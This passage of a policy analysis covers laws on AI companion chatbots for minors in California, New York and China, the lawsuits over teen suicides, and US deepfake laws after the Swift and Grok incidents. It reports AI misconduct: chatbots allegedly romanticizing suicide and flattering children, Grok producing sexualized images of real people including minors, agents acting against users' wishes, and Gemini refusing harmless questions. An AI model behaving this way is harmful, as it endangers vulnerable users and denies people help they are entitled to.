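The law then lists 14 kinds of behavior that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges. Others are common in engaging chatbots, including excessive praise, claims to be conscious, simulated romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The rule on romantic interest would cover the conversations that Meta's leaked guidelines allowed.

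Most of this takes effect on 1 July 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm and their parents can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, the default settings and similar protections, not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

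#### Parental alerts and audits

When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child an easy way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. A company can therefore choose the helpline and tell the parents nothing, although news coverage and the legislature's own summary described alerts to parents as a requirement. Notice to a parent becomes mandatory, where practicable, once the operator knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. If the law had been in force in April 2025, it would not have guaranteed Adam Raine's parents a warning.

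There is a decent argument for the weaker version. Some children are suicidal because of their parents, and the law forbids an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. A teenager who expects a chatbot to inform on them may also stop telling it anything. But the law is named after a boy whose parents say they did not know, so leaving the choice to companies is surprising.

Section 21814 of the law requires the independent audits that the Associated Press reported. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and another is due every two years. The auditor must have access to the necessary documents, and the operator must send a summary of the findings to the attorney general. The attorney general can demand the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The section has two versions, and which one applies depends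 on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. That would probably exempt Character.AI, whose chatbot started the events that led to the law. The audits also check whether a company has followed the law's procedures, not whether children are safer.

The drafting also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to protect known minors, including the three-hour reminders. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, but the replacement duties don't begin until July. Read literally, the law gives children less specific protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026, although the suicide protocol for all users continues.

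#### Age checks and the loss of useful support

Rules for children require companies to know who is a child, and critics of online age checks worry that adults will have to hand over identity documents to use ordinary services. SB 1119 mostly avoids this problem. Chatbot operators can rely on the user's age bracket, which another California law requires phones and app stores to pass on, or they can apply the child protections to everyone. If they rely on the age bracket, a teenager who set up the phone with a false birth date may count as an adult.

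A more serious worry is that the rules will take help away from children who have nobody else to talk to. A one-hour limit could end a conversation at a bad moment, and the law makes no exception to it for a child in crisis. But the law requires referrals to a crisis service and allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. It also exempts information needed for a child's safety from the restriction on memory, so a chatbot could still remember an earlier suicidal message.

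Companies may also respond by banning minors. Most of SB 1119 applies only to operators who allow minors, so a ban is the cheapest way to comply. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid a similar outcome. The harm would depend on what the excluded teenagers did instead. Some would talk to people more, while others would lie about their age and use the adult version without the new protections.

### New York's list of banned features

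New York's second law, S9051B, also restricts how chatbots behave. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media and introduced it in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that the Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, reportedly said that it was inspired by the case of a 16-year-old, a description that fits Raine. His remark comes from an automated summary of the debate in Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*, which may be inaccurate.

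Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign. It bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person, use flattery, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behavior. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it also may not imply that it has a relationship with the child or present something as its personal opinion. The attorney general can sue for damages and seek to have a chatbot shut down or data destroyed.

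| Measure | Status | Approach | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosures, break reminders, suicide protocol, annual reports | Injured individuals |
| AB 1064, California | Vetoed in October 2025 | No companion chatbots for children if harm is foreseeable | Never took effect |
| SB 1119, California | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, time limits, limits on behavior, audits from 2029 | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
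| S9051B, New York | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Ban on a dozen features for minors | Attorney general |

In about a year, the two states went from requiring warnings to regulating the product itself. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that this could become a model for other states in 2027. The change makes sense, because a reminder that a chatbot is not human does little for a teenager who already knows that and is attached to it anyway. If the attachment is the danger, lawmakers have to address the features that create it.

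Design rules are harder to write, however. Gluck pointed out that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old shows a chatbot a short story and asks whether it is good, an honest "I think the ending is excellent" might count as flattery, a personal opinion or both. California's law has similar terms, but it bans praise only when it is "disproportionate to the context" and requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results.

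Businesses complained about the scope of New York's bill as well. An earlier version would have covered tutoring programs, coding assistants and customer service bots, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Legislators later replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "AI companion", but the new definition still depends on ongoing, adaptive responses, which a good tutoring program also gives. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* includes a section on rulemaking, so officials may be able to clarify the terms, but they had only about nine weeks between Hochul's signature and when the law takes effect.

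#### Whether these are limits on speech

The American constitution protects speech from government restriction, and a ban on chatbots giving opinions or flattery seems to restrict speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because games are a form of expression and the state could not show that they caused harm. Companies could make the same argument about chatbots, and the evidence that chatbots cause suicides is not obviously stronger than California's evidence about games. Lawmakers have a stronger legal position when they regulate sexual material. In 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages.

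Character.AI used the speech defense against Garcia. Its lawyers compared her suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. One trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, so the New York law may well provide the first real test of the defense.

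The best reply to the objection is that these laws regulate a product. Nobody at the company chooses to tell a particular child that the chatbot loves them, and a session limit or a ban on push notifications has little to do with any message. This argument works well for the default settings in SB 1119 but less well for New York's rule on personal opinions, which directly regulates what a chatbot says.

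### Congress and China

Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The bill would go further than either California or New York. Congress returned to the subject with a House package in June 2026 and Senate committee votes in August, but in late October the Associated Press still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". By then, several states had passed laws in response to the same witnesses and stories, so a lack of vivid cases cannot explain why Congress had done less.

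In December 2025, China's internet regulator published similar draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft would require these services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, obtain a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions, and have a human employee take over when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide. The last requirement is stricter than anything in SB 1119.

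No Chinese parent played a role like Garcia's. A regulator that can issue rules on its own does not need a policy window in a legislature, and Chinese officials may have learned from the American cases without waiting for a case in China. Incidents are not the only way to get rules on chatbot design, but the comparison suggests that they matter most for speed and timing in systems where many people have to agree.

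### How the lawsuits stand

The courts have moved more slowly than the legislatures. In one important ruling in Garcia's case, Judge Conway allowed her to treat the Character.AI app as a "product". K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the judge also let claims proceed against an upstream technology provider. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. As a result, no jury has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeals court has reviewed the ruling.

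California's courts combined the Raine case with other suits over ChatGPT from several counties into one proceeding in San Francisco because the cases raise common questions, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. By December the proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

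Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas someone suing a service provider usually has to prove negligence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say it is defective because its designers put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If the families win, the same rule could apply when a frontier model causes other kinds of damage.

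State attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

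A claim about deception may be easier to prove than a claim about a death. The states have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, which its internal documents might reveal. They do not have to show that a particular person would have survived without ChatGPT. They can also rely on existing consumer protection laws, without needing a law specific to chatbots.

Besides children's safety, the suits raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. This gives some support to the idea that work on visible harms builds the capacity to deal with larger ones, since the same lawyers are now asking courts to examine both. But the claims rely more on old consumer law than on the new chatbot laws, and courts have not yet ruled on any of them.

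### Whether the laws work

Companies have changed their chatbots since the deaths became public. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI's results in its own tests of difficult conversations about suicide also improved that autumn.

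The companies made all of these changes before SB 243 came into force in January 2026. They may have acted because they expected laws, but lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of both are at least as likely to have been the reason. Most of the changes would probably have happened even if SB 243 had never passed.

Independent tests show that chatbots have more trouble with questions about suicide that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous to answer. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. ChatGPT and Claude reliably answered the least risky questions and declined to answer the most dangerous ones directly, but the chatbots were inconsistent on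 the questions in between. Gemini was more reluctant to answer at all, even when the question was harmless.

The models in that study are now out of date, and the researchers asked only single questions, while the lawsuits describe conversations that went on for weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. SB 1119 partly addresses this problem by requiring operators to have effective controls against the gradual weakening of safety measures if they turn on memory by default for older teenagers. Limits on long conversations are one option in the law. A session limit may help for the same reason, although nobody seems to have tested whether one hour is the right length.

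In a more recent case, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family's lawsuit alleges that when Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, it continued the conversation and romanticized death. If the allegations are true, the safeguards failed months after OpenAI had announced improvements. The case would not show that SB 243 failed, because that law protects users in California.

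SB 243's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will count crisis referrals, but that number could rise because more users are suicidal, because the software detects more of them, or because it sends helpline numbers to people who are not suicidal. Regulators would learn more by running the same long test conversations on each major chatbot every few months and publishing the results.

The new laws could help researchers learn whether such restrictions protect teenagers. New York's restrictions start in January 2027 and California's time limits in July, while most states have neither. If companies apply the rules only where they must, researchers could compare how teenagers in different states use chatbots, and how often they reach crisis services, before and after each date. Deaths among teenagers in any one state are too rare to show an effect quickly. If companies apply the same settings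 nationwide to save trouble, more children will get the protections, but it will be much harder to find out whether they help.

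## From viral sexual deepfakes to takedown laws

Sexual deepfakes had been common for years before one made international news. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Redditor who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces placed on other women's bodies. In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that tracked such videos, found 14,678 deepfakes online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, was still using the 96% figure in 2024, although it covered only videos and the fakes that circulate in schools are often still images.

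Members of Congress had proposed laws long before most voters had heard of the problem. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced a bill in 2019 that would have required people to label the deepfakes they created, and tried again in 2021 and 2023. Her bill covered deepfakes of every kind, including political ones, which made it easy to oppose on free speech grounds. Joe Morelle, another New York Democrat, wrote a narrower bill in 2022 that would have made sharing sexual deepfakes a federal crime and let victims sue. The full House never voted on either bill. The failure of Morelle's bill suggests that even a narrow, workable proposal needed an event to draw attention to it.

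### Taylor Swift and the DEFIANCE Act

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account that posted it. X blocked searches for Swift's name for several days, and the White House called the images alarming.

On 30 January, less than a week after the images spread, a bipartisan group of senators led by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the DEFIANCE Act. They could move so fast because Congress had already created a federal right to sue over real intimate images in 2022, which the new bill would extend to fakes.

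Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* describes the current version of the bill, which would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Victims would have ten years to sue, and labeling the image as fake would not be a defense.

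The bill would have been of limited use to Swift because the people who made and first spread the images were mostly anonymous. It would also do little for a schoolgirl targeted by a classmate who can't pay damages. It would help most against an adult whom the victim can identify, such as a former partner.

The Senate passed the bill without opposition in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it. According to Axios (2025), advocates thought in May 2025 that it was on a "gliding path". The Senate passed it again without opposition on 13 January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The following week, its supporters said talks with House leaders were making progress, according to Mollenkamp.

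The House has still not voted on either version of the bill. The Senate's is at the House desk, and the House's own has been in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025, the Riverfront Times reported. The media personality Paris Hilton, who has counted more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of herself online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. The bill will expire for the second time if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

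### Elliston Berry and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, when Elliston Berry was 14, a classmate in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nude images, then shared them on Snapchat. Her mother tried for about nine months to get Snapchat to remove the images. The company removed them only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, intervened.

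Cruz unveiled the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 18 June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Democratic senator Cory Booker delayed it over vague wording and possibly excessive criminal penalties but gave way under public pressure, according to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch. The bill passed the Senate that December, but the House did not take it up in time. In the next Congress, the Senate passed it again on 13 February 2025, the House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

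The bill became law 11 months after it was announced, which is quick for Congress, especially for a law that requires social networks to remove content.

### Why the less famous victim's bill became law first

Swift's case drew far more attention than Berry's, and Durbin's bill, the DEFIANCE Act, had a five-month start. It would create no liability for platforms, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires them to run a removal service or face fines. Some digital rights groups that distrusted the takedown rules supported the right to sue. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* praises the bill as a model for AI legislation. Anyone judging only by the two texts would probably have expected the DEFIANCE Act to pass first.

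Unlike Swift, Berry campaigned for the bill. She and her mother spoke to Congress and appeared with First Lady Melania Trump, who made the bill her main legislative cause. Their story also showed the problem the bill would fix, since the family had spent months asking a company to delete an image of a child.

But the DEFIANCE Act has also had determined campaigners, including Hilton; Ocasio-Cortez, who is herself a target of sexual deepfakes; and Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student whose schoolmates made fakes of her in the same month that Berry was targeted. Both bills had a sympathetic young victim willing to speak in public, so that cannot by itself explain their different outcomes.

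The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act were meant to help similar victims, but their sponsors differed more. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House in 2025. Cruz chaired the Senate committee responsible for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and few Republicans wanted to oppose the First Lady, who supported it. The DEFIANCE Act's lead sponsors were Democrats. Four people working on that bill told Politico that House Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez gave a similar explanation in DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026).

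These sources are anonymous or have an interest in the story. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" and said he was discussing it with Laurel Lee, its Republican co-sponsor, but gave no timetable. Party rivalry also explains the first failure less well, since the House let both bills lapse in 2024. Still, rivalry seems the best explanation for ten months without a House vote, because the bill has nearly 60 co-sponsors from both parties, no sizable organized opposition and two unanimous votes in the Senate.

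If this is right, incidents helped put both bills on the agenda, but control of the House calendar decided which became law. Another scandal may therefore do little for the DEFIANCE Act. The Grok images caused a bigger scandal than the Swift ones, but the bill got only as far as it had in 2024.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act does

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two main parts, a criminal offense for individuals and a requirement that platforms remove content.

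The crime is knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove four things:

- The person did not consent to its publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
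- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For an image of a minor it is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The law also criminalizes threats to publish, but not making a deepfake and keeping it private.

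The Act covers only forgeries that are "indistinguishable" from real images, so a defendant could argue that a less convincing fake is legal to publish, however humiliating it is. In the first case under the Act, a woman could tell that the images of her were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched, Beck reported. The man in that case pleaded guilty, so no judge had to rule on the question. The DEFIANCE Act also covers only realistic fakes, but it rules out the defense that a label identified the image as fake.

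The removal duty began on 19 May 2026, a year after the criminal ban took effect. It applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly offer a forum for users' content, and to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate imagery. Email services, broadband providers and sites that mostly choose their own content, such as newspapers, are exempt. A platform must explain in plain language how to request a removal. After a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies.

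#### One notice from start to finish

Suppose a 16-year-old learns at 8 p.m. on a Monday that a classmate has posted a fake nude image of her on a social network. She, or a parent acting for her, fills in the network's form. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image (usually a link), a short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and contact details. She does not have to prove the image is fake, because the Act treats real and fake images alike.

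The network receives the form at 9 p.m., so it has until 9 p.m. on Wednesday. The FTC enforces this part of the Act. In business guidance published when enforcement began, it suggested giving each request a number so that victims can track it (FTC, 2026).

By Wednesday the network deletes the post and looks for copies. Platforms usually do this by computing a short code, called a hash, from each image file and searching for the same code elsewhere. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops the picture or adds a caption. Other methods can match altered copies, but the Act mentions only "identical" ones. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, points out that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable effort. If the classmate's friends have posted a cropped version, the girl may have to report it separately. She will also have to send a separate request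 to every other website that hosts the picture.

If the image is still up after Wednesday night, she can report the network at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The agency can investigate and seek up to $53,088 per violation, but none of that money goes to her. The Act gives her no right to sue the network, and only the DEFIANCE Act would give her a federal claim against the classmate. She can also go to the police or the FBI, but federal prosecutors seldom charge children.

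A two-day takedown deadline is less useful when an image spreads quickly. In Berry's case, it would have cut the delay from about nine months to two days. In Swift's, the best-known post got 45 million views before it came down after 17 hours, and X would still have met the deadline.

### False notices, encryption and selective enforcement

Free speech groups objected more to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty than to the crime it created. They mainly fear that people will use the duty to get lawful material removed. This has long happened in the United States with copyright, which has had a similar notice system since 1998. Unlike the Act, the copyright system can hold people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent a claim, and it lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice to have it restored.

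The incentives also favor deletion. Platforms risk a fine for leaving up an unlawful image but are immune from lawsuits for removing a lawful one in good faith. If a moderator thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, the expected penalty for ignoring it could be as much as 1% of the $53,088 maximum, or about $530. The real figure is far lower, since the FTC will never hear of most violations and will rarely seek the maximum, but even a few dollars is more than it costs to delete a post.

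Supporters can reply that over-removal matters less here than in copyright. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is sexual, and losing a lawful nude image for a few days is a smaller harm than leaving up a fake of a 14-year-old. This is convincing in most cases, but weaker for adult performers, whose income depends on images that a malicious stranger could report, and for images of public importance. The photographs of naked prisoners abused at Abu Ghraib are plainly a matter of public concern, which protects a person who publishes them from prosecution, but the removal duty has no such exception. Congress could have reduced these problems with little harm to victims by adding a penalty for knowingly false requests and a way to appeal after removal.

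Encryption is a more technical problem. The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC counts messaging services among the platforms it covers. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company cannot search for copies. Critics worry that companies will weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones to be sure they comply. Supporters can point to the word "reasonable", since a company can hardly be expected to find copies in messages it cannot read. A court would probably agree, but Congress could have settled the matter by exempting encrypted messages as it did email.

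The last major objection is that a government could enforce the law selectively, pressing hard on platforms it dislikes and ignoring failures by friendly ones. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners of the FTC, which enforces the law. The same month he told Congress, perhaps jokingly, that he would use the TAKE IT DOWN Act himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

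So far there is little sign of favoritism. The FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies before the deadline, including X, whose owner had been one of Trump's biggest donors. But reminders are easy to send, so a better test will be which companies the agency fines. The 48-hour limit makes favoritism easier to detect than a vaguer law would, because a victim with a dated request can show that a platform missed the deadline.

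### The Grok images

The Grok scandal began at the end of December 2025, when users of X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. The result appeared publicly under her post. Some of the pictures were of children. Musk at first treated the trend as a joke and called one edited picture of himself "perfect", according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn of the technology blog Techdirt. He later said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

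The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty was not yet in force, but even if it had been, no system that relies on victims to report pictures one at a time could have kept up.

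Many of the pictures would also have fallen outside the Act. Its definition of an intimate image comes from the 2022 law on real images, which requires nudity or sexual conduct. A woman whom Grok has put into a bikini may feel just as humiliated, but the image usually does not qualify. The Act also does not restrict Grok itself, because it regulates the publication and removal of images rather than the tools that make them.

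Governments reacted within days, mostly with powers they already had.

| Place | Existing powers | New law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | California's attorney general investigated xAI; police arrested some users | The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which is not yet law |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act; ministers activated an offense that Parliament had passed in 2025 | Ministers promised a ban on nudification tools |
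| European Union | The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act | A ban on nudification tools in amendments to the AI Act |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Regulators temporarily blocked Grok | None needed for the blocks |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards. Blocking a chatbot also cuts off everyone who uses it for ordinary purposes, and a government that can do it overnight can do it for worse reasons, but it gave X an immediate reason to act.

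Britain's response shows how an incident can speed up an existing law without shaping its content. In 2025, Parliament had made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody else ever sees it, but ministers had not yet brought the offense into force. They did so on 6 February, within weeks of the Grok images.

X changed Grok before any new law took effect. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. British ministers criticized this as turning abuse into a premium service. Less than a week later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Investigations, blocks and bad publicity came in the same fortnight, so nobody can say which influenced X most.

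### Bans on nudification tools

Takedown laws leave a gap because they apply only after someone has made and posted an image. Nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are easy to find. When San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, his office counted 200 million visits to them in six months. In July 2026 he demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudification apps from their stores, Beck reported.

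On 20 May 2026, the day after enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act began, the FTC warned 12 companies behind nudification tools that they appeared to be violating it. The companies apparently had no process for victims to request removals. Congress did not ban the tools themselves, so a site could add a request form, honor the requests and keep producing fake nudes. It is also unclear whether a site that shows an image only to the user who ordered it is a "covered platform" under the Act. The warnings may still deter some operators.

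Minnesota has banned nudification tools. Legislators introduced the bill in 2025, before the Grok images, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick thinks people should shun both the apps and Grok's makers, but he considers the law "ridiculously overbroad". The legal difficulty is that general image software can make nudes of consenting adults and fictional people as well as fakes of real victims. A law against publishing a particular image without consent targets the harm directly, while a ban on the tool also affects lawful uses. Legislators can avoid this by confining the ban to products designed or sold for undressing real people, or by requiring makers of general tools to take reasonable precautions.

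In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the omnibus, mainly to simplify and postpone some of its rules. After the Grok scandal, European lawmakers added a ban on nudification apps to the omnibus because it was the nearest available bill. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a consultancy, gave December 2026 as the reported start of enforcement, so it is too early to see any effect. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the scandal made the issue urgent and lawmakers could act on it through a bill written for a different purpose.

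British ministers likewise chose a bill already before Parliament, the Crime and Policing Bill, for their ban on making and supplying nudification tools. The government was also using that bill to let approved organizations test whether AI models can produce child abuse imagery. Ministers had announced the ban in December 2025, shortly before the Grok images spread, so the scandal made an existing plan more urgent.

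No ban will remove all the tools. James Strahler, the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and access to more than 100 web-based models, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Closing any one of them would not have stopped him. Anyone with a decent computer can also run a freely available image model at home, where no company can refuse the request. But most schoolchildren who make fake nudes probably use whatever an app store or search engine shows them first, so a ban that only makes the tools harder to find could still prevent many cases.

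### What the first prosecutions achieved

Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler harassed at least six women with threats and sexual images, both real and AI-generated. He sent some of the images to a victim's co-workers. He also made sexual images of boys from his community. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and on 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

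The sentence is weak evidence of the new law's effect. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years, so at least 13 of his 15 years came from his convictions for cyberstalking and for obscene images of children. Prosecutors could have brought those charges without the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act took effect only on 19 May 2025, a few weeks before his federal arrest, and could not apply to anything he had published before that date.

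The federal law might have made more difference if it had existed sooner, because a clear federal crime would have given investigators a reason to take the images seriously from the start. Cole notes that Ohio has no law aimed specifically at deepfakes. Local police first arrested Strahler in January 2025 and charged him with misdemeanors, and he resumed the harassment after his release.

By July 2026 the Justice Department had charged at least two more men, both in New York. One allegedly posted deepfakes of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, some made from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. In June, American authorities seized two websites that specialized in fakes of famous women, after a tip from Italy, and French police arrested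 a man who allegedly helped run them. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, an anti-pornography group that campaigned for the law, treats the seizures as evidence that the law is working.

Seizing a large site can remove many images at once, so it is a better use of investigators' time than pursuing individual users. The operators can reopen under another name, but they lose their audience and their place in search results.

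Three prosecutions in 14 months are few compared with the number of victims. In a survey published in 2025 by Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, about 6% of American teenagers said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. The United States has more than 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so that would be over a million victims. Surveys can overstate rare experiences, but even if Thorn's figure were ten times too high, there would be more than 100,000. Most would have been targeted by someone they knew at school, the kind of case federal prosecutors are least likely to take.

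States handle more of those cases. Beck reported that almost every state had passed some law on deepfakes before Congress acted, and Ballotpedia counted 47 such states by mid-2025. That count includes states whose laws cover only election deepfakes or only images of children, so it overstates how well states protect victims. Police may also be unable to use the laws that do exist. Experts told Michigan Public for *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

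A low number of prosecutions does not prove that a criminal law has failed, because the law can also deter people. Recorded crime is an equally poor measure of success. In South Korea, where a wave of sexual deepfakes on the messaging app Telegram caused a national scandal, police recorded about 180 cases in 2023 and 1,200 in 2024, the year the country toughened its law. Some of the increase was surely new abuse, but victims were also more willing to report it and police were looking harder for it.

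### Whether platforms remove images faster

The removal duty is more promising than the criminal offense, because it can help a victim who never learns who made the image. The best evidence for it comes from 2024, before it took effect, when Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X from accounts they had created for the study. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the other 25 after three weeks.

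The images were equivalent, so the difference almost certainly came from how the researchers reported them. Copyright law exposes a platform to lawsuits if it ignores a valid notice, while in 2024 X could ignore its own policy without legal consequences. Congress designed the TAKE IT DOWN Act to give victims of sexual images the kind of leverage that copyright owners already had. The study covered only one platform and used images of people who did not exist, but it is good evidence that a legal duty with penalties can get images removed when a voluntary policy does not.

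It is hard to tell whether the Act has worked since May 2026, because it does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject or how long they take. Without those numbers, neither side can settle its argument. A low rejection rate could still mean either that nearly all the requests were genuine or that platforms were deleting everything on demand. The FTC could publish its complaint totals by platform without a new law, and Congress could pass a one-page law requiring platforms to publish the rest.

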